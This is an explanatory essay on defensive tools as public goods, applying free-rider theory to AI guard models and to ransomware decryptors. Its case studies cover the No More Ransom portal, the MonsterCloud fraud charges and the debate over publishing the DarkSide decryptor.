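# Shared defensive artifacts as public goods in AI safety

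## What shared defensive artifacts are and why too few are made

A shared defensive artifact is a countermeasure that can be copied (a tool, a rule, a data set, a model or a patch) and that its maker lets others use for free. Some kinds are decades old in computer security, and others arrived with language models. A decryptor is a program that restores files encrypted by ransomware, so the victim doesn't have to pay the attacker. A signature is a machine-readable pattern that a scanner uses to recognise a known threat. A patch is a change to a program's code that closes a flaw. A set of attack prompts is a collection of known jailbreaks that other developers can try on their own models. A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. A guard model is a classifier, usually itself a language model, that labels another AI system's inputs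 or outputs as allowed or not. Testing software runs an AI model through prepared tasks and records how it behaves.

Shared defensive artifacts can cost a lot to make and almost nothing to copy. AI safety research in general is similar, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), a study of insurance as a way to regulate AI developers. The spending comes up front, and much of the benefit goes to people who paid none of it. Economists have a well-developed theory of such goods, which mainly predicts that people acting separately will supply too little of them.

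### Public goods, club goods and free samples

A good is non-rival when each person's consumption of it "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption", as Paul Samuelson put it in 1954 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*). A few years later, Richard Musgrave proposed a further test, non-excludability, which a good passes when its provider cannot practicably keep people from using it. A streetlight, for example, also shines on the neighbour who did not pay. Economists usually reserve the name "public good" for things that pass both tests. A club good is non-rival but excludable. A half-empty cinema, for example, can seat one more viewer without taking anything from the rest, but can turn away anyone without a ticket.

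Defensive artifacts are almost perfectly non-rival. One hospital can run a decryptor without leaving less of it for others, and *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that a defence is often worth more when more people adopt it. Whether an artifact is excludable depends on its maker, who can always put the file behind a password or a licence fee. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, gives the textbook itself as an example of a good whose makers could charge for it but prefer not to. Shared artifacts are likewise public goods because their makers choose not to restrict them. That choice is hard to undo for a version that thousands of people have already downloaded, but the maker can still restrict the next version.

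An artifact shared only with paying or vetted members is a club good. A club can prevent free riding (benefiting from a good without helping to pay for it) by charging its members, and it can keep a defence hidden from attackers. But outsiders go unprotected, even though serving them would cost almost nothing.

Free samples of a paid product belong in neither group. Suppose a security company lets anyone send a thousand prompts a month to a guard model on its own servers. The company has to pay for the computing time each prompt uses, can close the service tomorrow, and makes the offer to attract subscribers. A practical test is whether users could keep running the tool and pass it on after the company changed its mind, as they could with a model they can download and redistribute but not with a trial account.

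Equal access does not guarantee equal protection, either. In *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, James Buchanan gives the example of a fire station that serves a whole town but benefits the house next door more than the house across the river. Similarly, the builder of a guard model affects who benefits most by choosing its training data. A model trained mainly on English prompts would protect English-language applications better than others.

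### How much one user will pay for

Samuelson's theory also specifies how much of a public good there should be. A loaf of bread is worth baking if the one person who eats it values it at more than its cost. An improvement to a shared tool benefits every user, so the best level is the one at which the sum of all users' marginal benefits (what each gains from one more unit) equals the marginal cost. *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom, 1993) treats this as the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, provided that the taxes that pay for the good do not distort people's choices. A self-interested user, however, stops paying once their own marginal benefit has fallen to the marginal cost.

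A small example shows how much the two rules can differ. Suppose a shared guard model of quality q costs q to produce. User i gains 2·a_i·√q, where a_i measures how much is at stake for that user. The square root means that early improvements help more than later ones. One more unit of quality is worth a_i/√q to user i and costs 1, so a user acting alone would stop at q = a_i².

If one large firm has a = 4 and nine small firms each have a = 1, the large firm buys q = 16. Each small firm would have bought q = 1 on its own, but at q = 16 another unit is worth only a quarter of its cost to a small firm, so the small firms add nothing. The stakes of all ten firms sum to 4 + 9 = 13, so the best level for the group is 13² = 169, and the large firm supplies less than a tenth of that.

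| | Quality | Large firm's net gain | Each small firm's net gain | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm acts alone | 16 | 16 | 8 | 88 |
| Best level, with cost shared in proportion to stake | 169 | 52 | 13 | 169 |

All ten firms would be better off at the best level, but that level is not self-sustaining because each of the nine small firms gains by not paying its share. A small firm's share of the cost there is 13. If one small firm withholds its share, quality falls from 169 to 156 and the firm loses a benefit of only about 1.

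The example also matches the theory when the group changes. With ninety-nine small firms instead of nine, the best level rises to 103², or 10,609, but the large firm still supplies only 16. If four more small firms replace the large one, the stakes still sum to 13 and the best level stays at 169, but supply falls to 1 because no single firm has a large stake.

Mancur Olson built much of his work on this lopsidedness. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) imagined two allied countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face the same cost of defence. Once Big Atlantis has bought as much as it wants, Little Atlantis has more than it would have bought alone, so it buys none. The result is softened because a country that gets free defence is in effect richer and may spend some of the gain on more defence, but the large member still pays more than its share. In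 Olson and Zeckhauser's NATO figures for 1964, the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The fit is loose, since Portugal, with the second-smallest economy in the alliance, spent 7.7%. Zeckhauser later saw the same pattern in the oil cartel OPEC, where Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, bore the heaviest burden of cutting output to keep prices up.

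The people an AI system harms are often neither its developer nor its customers, and the ten firms' sums leave them out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Suppose outsiders have a combined stake of 7 in the quality of the guard model. The best level is then 20², or 400, but even a perfectly run club of the ten firms would stop at 169. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in preparations for AI emergencies, which benefit many parties while the cost falls on whichever developer slows down or pays for standby capacity.

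Real people contribute more than the theory predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a typical laboratory game in which each of ten students gets €10 and secretly decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everybody gives everything, each ends with €20. A student who gives nothing while the others give everything ends with €28, so a purely selfish player gives nothing. Groups in such experiments usually contribute between 40% and 60% of the ideal total. They give less in later rounds and more if they can talk face to face. Students with €10 are a poor stand-in for companies with shareholders, but strong initial goodwill often fades in volunteer software projects too.

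### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

In the cases so far, contributions add up. They can also combine in other ways, an idea that the economist Varian takes from Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 work and illustrates with a walled city in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. If the wall's strength depends on all the builders' combined work, the case is one of total effort. If attackers will come over at the lowest point, only the weakest link counts. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the case is best shot, where the value to everyone depends on the single best contribution.

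Lists of signatures, vulnerability databases and sets of attack prompts are close to total-effort goods, since each contributor has seen attacks that the others have not and every entry adds something. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, gives a formal reason to care about such pooling. In Bono's model, a defender has many systems to protect, and the outcome depends mainly on how far information about an attack on one system helps to detect attacks on the others. If the information carries over fully, the number of systems does not matter. If it does not carry over at all and the defence spreads thin, protection at each system shrinks towards zero as the number of systems grows. A company can pool information across its own systems, but a campaign against many companies is visible only in data that no single company has. Bono expects firms to overspend on private defences, which partly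 divert attackers to other firms, and to underspend on shared information. Bono bases the claim about underspending on general public-good reasoning and has not derived it for a population of defenders.

Weakest-link problems arise more in using an artifact than in making it. If one unpatched machine is enough to let an intruder in, a patch protects a network only when the slowest administrator has installed it. Varian finds that the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of effort for everybody, and that such systems become less reliable as more parties join. Free riding is mild because no party can rely on another's effort. If each of the ten firms must bear the cost of its own effort and only the lowest effort counts, they can settle at an effort of up to 1 each. That is 59% of the best level, 1.69, compared with 9% for the large firm's guard model.

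Decryptors are the clearest best-shot goods, because one program that reliably restores the files is enough and a second that does the same job adds little. A patch for a given flaw is similar, and so, roughly, is a guard model, since most users will pick the best one available. With the ten firms, the outcome is the same as under total effort: the large firm builds to 16 and the rest wait. Varian holds that the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost always does the work. That seems too hopeful where two firms have similar stakes. Suppose one has a = 4 and the other a = 3, and the firm with the smaller stake has already released a model of quality 9. Under total effort, the bigger firm would pay 7 more to raise it to 16 and end up slightly better off. Under best shot, it would have to pay the full 16 for its own model, for a net gain of 16, when using the free model as it stands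 gives it 24. So it free rides, and everyone is left with the weaker model. It therefore matters a good deal whether outsiders can improve an artifact or have to replace it, which is one practical argument for publishing source code and training data with the finished product.

Experiments support the ranking of the cases. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments in which people contributed in sequence under each rule. The theory predicts the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. The results strongly agreed, although people free ride far less overall than the traditional theory predicts.

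### Why firms give defences away, and why upkeep suffers

A best-shot good needs only one willing maker, and several private motives can produce one.

Reputation is the most obvious benefit. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Németh and Wachs, 2025) reviews research on why firms contribute to open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect, use and change. Contributing helps a firm build standing with developers and hire them. Start-ups that contribute are also more likely to be acquired, because their public code lets outsiders judge how good they are.

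Giving away an artifact can also help its maker sell something else. The owners of many British lighthouses once collected their fees in the ports, where ships could not avoid paying, and a security company can likewise give away a decryptor and charge for antivirus software. Economists call this coupling a public good with a private one. However, a security company that does no free work can undercut one that does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopping centre with free parking, whose neighbour builds no car park, lets its customers use the one next door and charges lower prices.

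A company that needs a testing tool anyway loses little by publishing it and may get repairs and extensions from outsiders in return. Németh and Wachs also cite evidence that firms which contribute code learn from doing so and become more productive than firms which only use it. Weakest-link problems give large firms another reason to publish tools. In the earlier example, ten firms settle at an effort of 1 because the small ones will do no more. If a free tool halves the small firms' cost of effort, they become willing to go up to 4, and the large firm's net gain rises from 7 to 12. The large firm would therefore benefit from spending anything less than 5 on making that tool and giving it away. A big company with hundreds of small suppliers is in roughly this position.

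Influence over standards is harder to measure. If other companies adopt one firm's file format or its list of forbidden content, that firm's products already fit and its rivals have to adjust. Németh and Wachs list control over the software's direction among the benefits firms get from taking part, and they name projects such as Meta's PyTorch and Google's Kubernetes as foundations that many others have built on.

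In the worked example, motives like these raise the maker's stake. If a good guard model wins the large firm enough customers to raise its a from 4 to 6, the firm supplies 36 instead of 16, which is still far below 169. These motives also push firms towards tools that show off their skill or suit their other products, which may not be the tools that users need most.

More seriously, most of these motives are stronger on the day of release than two years later. Announcing a tool brings publicity that fixing its bugs does not, and the firm may have since moved its own products to something newer. Let q now be the quality maintained from year to year, at a yearly cost of q, and suppose the large firm's stake drops from 4 to 1 because it no longer uses the guard model. The nine small firms need the model as much as before, so the best level is still 10², or 100, but the most that any firm will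 now pay for is 1. The code is public, so any user could take over, but each still has a reason to hope that another will. Upkeep also consists of many small jobs, such as answering reports, checking changes and testing against new systems, so it is closer to total effort even when the original invention was a best shot.

Maintainers of open-source software in general, who review changes and fix flaws, are under strain. *Building a Method* (2026), a paper on how governments can measure the effect of public money for such software, reports that more than 96% of codebases contain open-source components and that maintaining them remains underpaid. Maintainers complain of burnout and of companies that use their work without giving anything back, and a growing number of AI-generated reports has made matters worse.

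Németh and Wachs measured what happened to the programming language Rust when it lost an important backer. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had developed Rust, and in August 2020 it abruptly laid off many of the people who worked on it. Across nearly 30,000 developers and 40,000 projects, weekly code contributions immediately fell by 9%, and their growth trend fell by 0.6 percentage points. Developers with Mozilla addresses had made only 1.1% of contributions in the first half of that year, so their absence can hardly explain the whole drop. Former Mozilla staff and their close collaborators mostly carried on, while newcomers and developers with looser ties held back. Németh and Wachs conclude that Mozilla's backing had signalled that Rust would last. This is a single case, and it concerns a programming language rather than a defence. But sudden exits are common enough. In OpenStack,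 a large open-source project for running cloud computers, more than half of the companies that joined in one version later withdrew.

The case for keeping up a common effort is, if anything, stronger for defences, because an attacker is working against them. Varian models a contest in which the chance of failure depends on the difference between the defender's effort and the attacker's. If effort costs the defender less, relative to what the defender stands to lose, than it costs the attacker relative to the prize, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter them. If the reverse is true, the defender has to make as much effort as possible. When ten firms share one defence, its single cost is weighed against the losses of all ten, so together they can win a contest that each would lose alone.

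Unlike a lighthouse, a defence faces opponents who can study it and adapt. The author of a piece of ransomware, for example, can study a published decryptor and fix the mistake it exploits. Bono's "adversarial discount" is the share of a defence's effectiveness lost to such adaptation. It grows as defenders invest more, because attackers then have more to gain from getting around the defence.

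## No More Ransom: how police and rival security firms came to share decryptors

No More Ransom is a website where ransomware victims can download decryptors for free. The Dutch National Police, the European Union's police agency Europol and two competing security companies, Kaspersky Lab and Intel Security, opened it on 25 July 2016. Many of the companies that supply the tools sell rival products. The site had well over a hundred tools within six years, although the simplest version of the theory of public goods would predict few.

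### Where decryptors come from

Ransomware typically locks files with the same kinds of encryption that protect online banking. It uses a secret key, and the criminals hold the only means of recovering that key, which they offer to sell. Deleting the malware doesn't unlock the files, and a well-made key would take too long to guess. Making a decryptor requires either the key or a mistake that lets someone work it out.

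By 2018 the No More Ransom portal had more than 40 tools, which *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2018) attributes to technical flaws in the malware. Usually the encryption method is sound but the criminals' programmers made mistakes in using it. *A Method for Decrypting Data Infected with Rhysida Ransomware* (2024) describes how researchers used errors in Rhysida's code to reconstruct its key and restore an encrypted system. The paper cites similar work on Magniber, whose developers had written their own random number generator, and on Ragnar Locker, whose developers had reused a key. If a generator's output follows a pattern, there may be few enough possible keys for a researcher to try them all.

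Police can get around even flawless encryption if they obtain the keys. In an October 2016 announcement on the news site Information Security Buzz, Kaspersky researcher Jornt van der Wiel described how security companies help them do this. The companies analyse the malware and scan the internet for connected systems. Their findings help the police locate and seize the criminals' servers, which may hold decryption keys that a company can then build into a tool. After an operation against the LockBit gang in February 2024, Japanese police, Britain's National Crime Agency and the FBI developed decryption tools with Europol's support, according to Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors. Silicon Republic's *FBI unveils 7,000 decryption keys to aid LockBit victims* (2024) reported that the FBI had more than 7,000 LockBit keys by June.

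Criminals occasionally publish the keys themselves. *《企業端點完美防禦》11-勒索軟體解密工具發展史與連結* (megakotaro, 2026), a Taiwanese guide to decryptors, gives the example of the AES-NI ransomware, whose author released the keys through a researcher's thread on a public forum, reportedly for fear of being blamed for a separate outbreak.

A decryptor usually works on only one family of ransomware, and sometimes only on certain versions. The first tool for GandCrab, one of the most aggressive strains of 2018, came out in February of that year. By the portal's third anniversary, partners had released a fourth GandCrab tool for the latest version, according to Europol's press release *No More Ransom* (2019).

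### Why rivals accepted one portal

No More Ransom grew out of a smaller case in 2015, when the Dutch police obtained keys from a server behind the CoinVault ransomware and Kaspersky used them to make a free decryptor. María Sánchez of Europol's cybercrime centre recalled in an interview with Montie, in *GCA Spotlight Series* from about 2019, that the Dutch already had experience of making decryptors with companies, "so everyone said let's cooperate on a bigger scale".

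Europol made the project more neutral and extended its reach. Sánchez said that people trust the agency, and police forces from 13 more countries signed up within three months of the launch. Intel Security, which soon went back to its old name, McAfee, was the second security vendor among the founders. Because it competed with Kaspersky, other companies had less reason to see the portal as a Kaspersky advertisement.

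Security companies could analyse malware from around the world but had no power to seize servers. Police had that power, but they often needed help to find the servers and to turn decryption keys into working software. The project also gave police a way to help victims when they could not arrest anyone, and its portal directs visitors to official reporting pages in nearly 40 countries. Even a company that joined only to promote the project could gain publicity from it, as the announcement in CYPFER's *NO MORE RANSOM PROJECT* illustrates.

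Security firms also had little reason to compete over decryptors. A victim needs one only once, for one strain, so a rival's free tool hardly threatens a firm's antivirus subscriptions. Each decryptor is a best-shot good, because one working tool per strain is enough, but a collection covering many strains is closer to a total-effort good, because each firm's tools add to it. A single list also makes every firm's tools easier to find. In December 2016 Bitdefender, Emsisoft, Check Point and Trend Micro all joined No More Ransom and added tools, as Professional Security reported. They would probably have been less willing to send victims to a competitor's website than to a shared one.

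Having a neutral host has also helped politically. Kaspersky is a Russian company, and in 2017 the United States barred its products from federal computers. Some later descriptions, including Montie's and CYPFER's, don't name Kaspersky as a founder, but the portal kept running under Europol. No More Ransom's partner page lists the police of Russia, Ukraine and Iran as supporters.

### Who contributes, who hosts and who pays

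The portal has three kinds of partners besides its four founders. Amazon Web Services and the security company Barracuda host the site. Associate Partners contribute decryption tools or keys. The partner page lists 23 of them, including five police forces, Poland's computer emergency team and a South Korean government agency. Most of the others are security companies. Supporting Partners promote the project, and some help in other ways, such as translating the site.

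Organisations that could not sign the project's legal agreement could still join as Supporting Partners, according to SecurityWeek (2016). The security company ESET joined as one in December 2016 and is now listed as an Associate, so a firm can start by publicising the project and contribute tools later.

Most No More Ransom partners never supply a decryptor. SecurityWeek's *NoMoreRansom Says 28,000 Victim Devices Decrypted* (2017) reported that after the first year the portal had 109 partners, but only nine of them had supplied its 54 tools. A few months earlier, Barracuda's *Ransomware fightback project gets bigger and stronger* (2017) had counted 76 partners and seven Associates. A minority makes the tools, much as Olson's theory would suggest, although a bank that translates a page or tells its customers about the site also helps. The number of partners therefore indicates the project's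 publicity better than its capacity to make decryptors.

The initiative had no budget when Sánchez described it. Europol alone managed the portal, with three staff who also had their regular jobs, and partners contributed everything else as staff time, code or hosting instead of money. No single donor can therefore end the project by cancelling a grant. But a coordinator without money cannot commission a decryptor that no partner wants to build, or pay someone to update an old one after its maker has lost interest.

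Sánchez explained who supplies the tools and who runs the site but mentioned no separate body that tests submissions. The tools' quality seems to depend largely on each maker's skill and reputation. *Crypto-Ransomware and Their Defenses* (2023) tried six decryptors and recovered files with only one, for a strain called Alcatraz. Emsisoft's tool for the Ragnarok strain failed because it did not support the ransom note in the sample. Six attempts are too few to judge the whole collection, and a well-made tool for one version of a strain can fail on another. Still, a victim who downloads a tool that appears to match may not recover any files.

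### How many people it has helped

The portal opened with four tools, in English only. A year later it had 54 tools for 104 families of ransomware, in 26 languages. By July 2022 it had 136 tools for 165 variants, in 37 languages, and more than 188 partners, according to Europol's *Hit by ransomware?* (2022). These appear to be the latest full official figures, and the tenth anniversary in July 2026 seems to have passed without a new count. The portal has since added tools for Black Basta, Rhysida, LockBit 3.0 and Akira, according to its home page.

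Official claims about the portal's effects are much less consistent. The first-year estimate of savings comes from ITPro's *No More Ransom saves ransomware victims £6.5 million*. The figures for 2021 come from Europol's *Unhacked* (2021), and Cyber Daily's *No to ransomware* (2022) attributes the last estimate in the table to Europol. The fourth column is the savings divided by the number of people or devices.

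| Date | Said to have recovered files | Ransom said to have been saved | Saving per person or device | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | 2,500 people | over $1 million | about $400 | Information Security Buzz |
| December 2016 | 6,000 people | $2 million | about $330 | SecurityWeek |
| July 2017 | 28,000 devices | £6.5 million | about £230 | ITPro |
| July 2019 | 200,000 people | $108 million | about $540 | Europol |
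| July 2021 | 6 million people | almost €1 billion | about €170 | Europol |
| July 2022 | 1.5 million people | $1.5 billion | about $1,000 | Cyber Daily |

The 2021 figure of 6 million probably counted downloads, since a running total cannot fall to 1.5 million in a year. *Decrypter FOMO No Mo’* (2021), which the partner Rapid7 published on the same anniversary, gave 6 million as the number of downloads. Europol and eu-LISA (2022), the EU agency that runs large police and border databases, both reported that 10 million people had downloaded tools and 1.5 million had decrypted their devices.

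The savings also suggest that the six million figure counts downloads, not victims helped. In 2022, 15% of downloaders had recovered their files. If the proportion was similar in 2021, six million downloads would mean about 900,000 recoveries and a saving of roughly €1,100 each, close to the 2022 figure. Eurojust still wrote in February 2024 that more than six million victims had benefited. EU Cyber Direct's *No More Ransom*, another account of the first five years, gives totals of 4.3 million people and $600 million.

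Even the number of visitors is uncertain. *Ransomware in Windows and Android Platforms* (2020) quotes a December 2016 McAfee report of 24.5 million visitors since the launch, whereas Europol counted just over 3 million individual visits by July 2019. The higher figure may include every request to the server, and loading a single page can generate dozens of requests.

The 1.5 million figure is the most useful of these because it is at least supposed to count recovered devices, but it is hard to check. The portal collects no data about victims, which helps people trust it but leaves the project's staff unable to ask them later whether a tool worked. Information about successful decryptions has to come from the companies that make the tools. Sánchez acknowledged that the project was looking for better ways to measure its impact.

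#### From recovered files to money saved

Bitdefender has explained how it estimates savings from its own decryptors. Its tool for the REvil strain, released in September 2021, had helped more than 1,500 companies in 83 countries. Those companies submitted their ransom notes during recovery, so Bitdefender could add up the demands, which came to about $600 million, or $400,000 per company. For other strains, it multiplied average demands by its data on tool use. The REvil tool made up less than 1% of its decryptor downloads. Europol's 2019 figures for GandCrab, nearly 40,000 people helped and roughly $50 million saved, work out at about $1,250 each. A small number of large companies can therefore add more to the total than a much larger number of home users.

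Victims would also not have paid every ransom demanded, since some would have bargained the price down, restored a backup or given up on the files. Researchers from Google, the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis and two American universities traced $25 million in ransom payments to 34 ransomware families over two years, according to SecurityWeek. No More Ransom's first-year estimate of £6.5 million, about $8 million at the time, equals roughly two-thirds of what those families collected in an average year. Yet by SecurityWeek's calculation, the portal had helped fewer than one in ninety of the users who encountered ransomware. The researchers will have missed some payments, and some of those users will have had software that blocked the attack. But the figures are easiest to reconcile if most victims never pay, in which case most of the 28,000 it helped would not have paid either.

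The portal's own contribution is smaller still, because many of the tools would have existed without it. Kaspersky had a free CoinVault decryptor before the launch, and victims can also use ID Ransomware, an independent site that identifies strains from uploaded files. When megakotaro uploaded a file locked by the TeslaCrypt strain, ID Ransomware identified it but No More Ransom offered no solution, although the portal has carried a TeslaCrypt tool. If, for illustration, a quarter of the 1.5 million people would otherwise have paid, and half of those would have found the same tool elsewhere, the portal's share of the $1.5 billion would be about $190 million.

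That would still be a large return on three part-time staff and donated hosting. It leaves out the benefit to people who would have lost their photographs or records for good, and the tools that exist only because the portal brought police and companies together. There is good evidence that the project has helped a great many people, but the headline savings are better read as an upper estimate of ransoms demanded than as money the portal kept from criminals.

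### What a decryptor cannot undo

Many victims will not find a decryptor on the site. Its home page warns that not every type of ransomware has a solution, and if the criminals have used encryption properly and kept their keys safe, there may never be one. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) reports more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. Many are short-lived and can disappear before anyone finds a flaw in them, and criminals can quickly assemble new versions from leaked code with the help of AI tools. A decryptor also does not necessarily stop a gang. Akira, one of the strains on the site's list, remained highly active in 2025.

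Timing matters as much as coverage. *Ransomware* (2024), a study of strains that attack Linux systems, points out that files are often useless by the time a free tool appears, months or years later. A hospital or factory pays because it cannot operate in the meantime, while a home user with locked family photographs can wait, so the portal probably serves individuals better than organisations.

A decryptor also can't stop criminals from publishing stolen data. Europol reports that extortion has shifted from selling victims access to their own files to demanding money to keep the files private. Companies have become better prepared for losing data than for having it leaked. A company with good backups doesn't need a decryptor, but criminals can still threaten it if they have copied its customer records.

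### What victims paid MonsterCloud

Victims who find no free tool may turn to a commercial recovery firm, whose claims they can rarely check. MonsterCloud, a company in Florida, warned its customers against paying ransoms and advertised "proprietary tools" and "advanced decryption techniques". Prosecutors allege that it had no such technology and that its owner, Zohar Pinhasi, secretly bought keys from the criminals, according to the US Department of Justice's *Known Cybersecurity Expert and Owner of Florida Ransomware Remediation Company Charged* (2026). In August 2023 he allegedly paid a ransom of about $8,200 and billed the client about $150,000. The department alleges that clients paid more than $19 million in total and criminals received more than $8 million. Pinhasi faces two counts of wire fraud and one of conspiracy, which a court has yet to decide.

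The charges mirror what the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2019 (Dudley, 2026, *Cybersecurity CEO Indicted for Allegedly Scamming Millions From Ransomware Victims*). When a researcher infected his own device and asked MonsterCloud for help, the company told him it could decrypt the files and immediately offered to pay the supposed attacker, who was the researcher himself (Greig, 2026, *DOJ charges ransomware recovery CEO for secretly paying hackers*). Pinhasi denied lying to clients and called his methods a trade secret. His paid spokesman John Pistole, a former deputy director of the FBI, said openly that paying the ransom was the business model. MonsterCloud's customers included local governments and police departments.

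It is unclear how many of these customers could have used a free decryptor. Some strains would have had none, leaving victims to pay or lose their files. Even those victims could have used a public list of tools to question the sales pitch. If a company promises to unlock a strain with no public decryptor, it may have an unpublished method, or it may plan to buy the key from the attackers.

The list of partners was less helpful. In April 2026, about seven years after ProPublica's investigation, No More Ransom still listed MonsterCloud as a Supporting Partner. Supporting Partners do not have to supply tools, so the listing did not show that MonsterCloud could decrypt anything, but a desperate business owner could easily have mistaken it for a police endorsement.

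## Publishing a decryptor or keeping it quiet: the DarkSide case

Publishing a decryptor on a site such as No More Ransom gives the criminals a reason to correct the mistake it exploits. Once they do, the tool works only on files they locked earlier. Some researchers therefore never announce that they can unlock a strain, and look for its victims privately instead. In 2021 they argued publicly with the security company Bitdefender over a tool for DarkSide, the ransomware that later shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States.

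### From a reused key to Colonial Pipeline

DarkSide appeared in August 2020 and typically demanded $5 million or more. In November the gang began supplying its software to partners, who carried out the attacks and kept most of each ransom. The gang made a mistake in the changeover, according to ProPublica's *The Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Hackers Had a Secret Weapon*. Each victim had previously had a different pair of keys, but now some shared a pair, so a key that one victim had bought could unlock another's files.

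Michael Gillespie, who runs the ID Ransomware site, came across the mistake in December, when a victim who had paid DarkSide asked him to speed up the gang's slow recovery program. Gillespie could not extract the key from the program, but Fabian Wosar of the security company Emsisoft could, and the two found that the key also unlocked other victims' Windows computers. Both men belonged to the Ransomware Hunting Team, a group of about a dozen volunteers. The team did not announce the discovery, but one member, Sarah White, asked companies that help businesses after break-ins to refer DarkSide victims to the team. The gang had mostly stopped work for Christmas, and the team expected to help dozens of victims in the new year.

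On 11 January 2021, Bitdefender's *Darkside Ransomware Decryption Tool* (2021) offered everyone a free decryptor. Bitdefender said it had not known about the earlier work. The next day DarkSide announced that it had fixed the problem, which it said had affected up to 40% of its keys, and thanked Bitdefender for the help.

SC Media's *DarkSide decryptor unlocks systems without ransom payment* reported the gang's claim that only two or three companies would benefit from the tool. *The ‘DarkSide’ Operators Respond to the Release of a Decryptor* (Toulas, 2021) reported that a few days later the gang put the number of affected targets at four, promised to compensate its partners and boasted that the publicity had brought in 20% more partners. The gang had good reason to play down its losses because it needed partners. Bitdefender said it had given technical support to more than a dozen victims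 and believed that many others had used the tool without help.

In May DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down, drivers rushed to buy petrol, and thousands of filling stations closed. Colonial paid $4.4 million for a decryption key.

ProPublica suggested that without Bitdefender's announcement, Colonial might have quietly restored its systems with Wosar and Gillespie's tool, but nobody can show that it would have. DarkSide would have had to leave the flaw unfixed for almost four more months, and Wosar and Gillespie conceded that the gang might soon have noticed it anyway, for example by reading a rescued victim's emails. By the gang's own figure, most of its keys were never affected. Since a decryptor only helps after an attack, the tool might have shortened the shutdown but could hardly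 have prevented it.

### Why researchers disagree

Wosar argues that publishing decryptors has become riskier as gangs have become richer. Early ransomware authors, who charged home users a few hundred dollars, often could not work out how someone had broken their code. Today's gangs employ skilled engineers who download a public decryptor, take it apart and fix the flaw it exploits within 24 hours.

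Emsisoft's *Hitting the BlackMatter gang where it hurts* describes the alternative, which is to keep the decryptor quiet. Emsisoft tells police forces and other trusted contacts which strains it can unlock, and they refer victims to it, which also gives victims a reason to report attacks. When DarkSide's members returned in July 2021 as BlackMatter, they made a new mistake, and Emsisoft used it to spare victims tens of millions of dollars in demands. The gang corrected the mistake within about three months, even though there had been no public announcement. At the time, Emsisoft was quietly exploiting flaws in about a dozen other active strains.

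Bitdefender's main reply is that most victims never hear of a decryptor that is shared quietly. Its threat research director, Bogdan Botezatu, told ProPublica that these victims lack the right contacts and will find a decryptor only through the news or a simple search. Alex Balan, writing for Bitdefender (2021), gave the example of a company with 100 employees and one part-time computer technician. Researchers cannot approach such a company either, because most victims keep attacks secret. Botezatu added that criminals can find out about a quietly shared tool by posing as victims, and Balan wrote that gangs regularly change their keys and methods anyway. In a formal statement, Bitdefender (2021) compared a decryptor to a vaccine that still helps people with the current variant of a virus, even though the virus is likely to mutate.

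The point about reach is strong. Bryan Vorndran, then head of the FBI's cyber division, testified to the House Oversight Committee that the bureau saw at best about 20% of intrusions in the country (*Cracking Down on Ransomware*, 2021). Emsisoft's private channels were also fragile. After someone leaked a BlackMatter ransom note, strangers used it to enter the gang's negotiation site and post insults. The gang locked the site down, and Emsisoft lost one of its best ways of finding victims.

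The vaccine comparison is less convincing because viruses don't mutate in response to public announcements. DarkSide had overlooked its mistake for at least a month, then fixed it a day after Bitdefender's post. Botezatu's warning about impostors is plausible, but an earlier case shows that an attacker who learns that a decryptor exists may still not know how it works.

### How long other secrets lasted

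In 2014 the developer of the CryptoDefense ransomware accidentally left the decryption key on each victim's computer. Emsisoft had a working decryptor within a day, searched support forums for victims and gave the tool to trusted volunteers. According to Emsisoft's *CryptoDefense*, the developer noticed after about five days and flooded Emsisoft's contact address with more than 30,000 emails, but could not tell how the company was unlocking the files. On 31 March a competitor, which ProPublica identifies as Symantec, described the mistake in a blog post, and a corrected version of the ransomware was spreading 24 hours later. By then at least 450 victims had contacted Emsisoft, which had unlocked at least 350 computers. The ransomware was later renamed CryptoWall and brought in $325 million, though the developer might well have found the mistake without Symantec's help.

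The method for decrypting Zeppelin, a Russian ransomware strain that appeared in December 2019, stayed secret much longer. Unit 221B, a small consulting firm in New Jersey, could work out the keys within hours if it had enough computers. It told the FBI but not the public. In May 2020, one manufacturer had held out for two weeks and was about to pay when an FBI agent rang and told it not to. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported that nearly two dozen organisations recovered this way before Unit 221B published its method in November 2022, by which time the gang had largely stopped. Other defenders had heard about the work in the meantime. *Cracking Zeppelin* (Hexacorn, 2022) describes using the same approach for clients, at a cost of a few hundred dollars in computing each time. The secret thus circulated for about two and a half years, apparently without the gang learning of it, but Unit 221B itself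 helped fewer than one victim a month.

Rhysida falls in between. Korean researchers published a paper on its flaw in February 2024, and South Korea's internet security agency distributed a free tool. Wosar then said he had found the flaw in May 2023 and had since decrypted hundreds of systems, according to The Hacker News' *Rhysida Ransomware Cracked* (2024). France's national response team had found it in June and the antivirus company Avast in October, and both had kept it private. The Korean team expected the gang to need some effort to fix the flaw, while Wosar called the fix trivial, according to IT Brew's *Korean researchers crack open Rhysida ransomware, release decryption tool* (2024).

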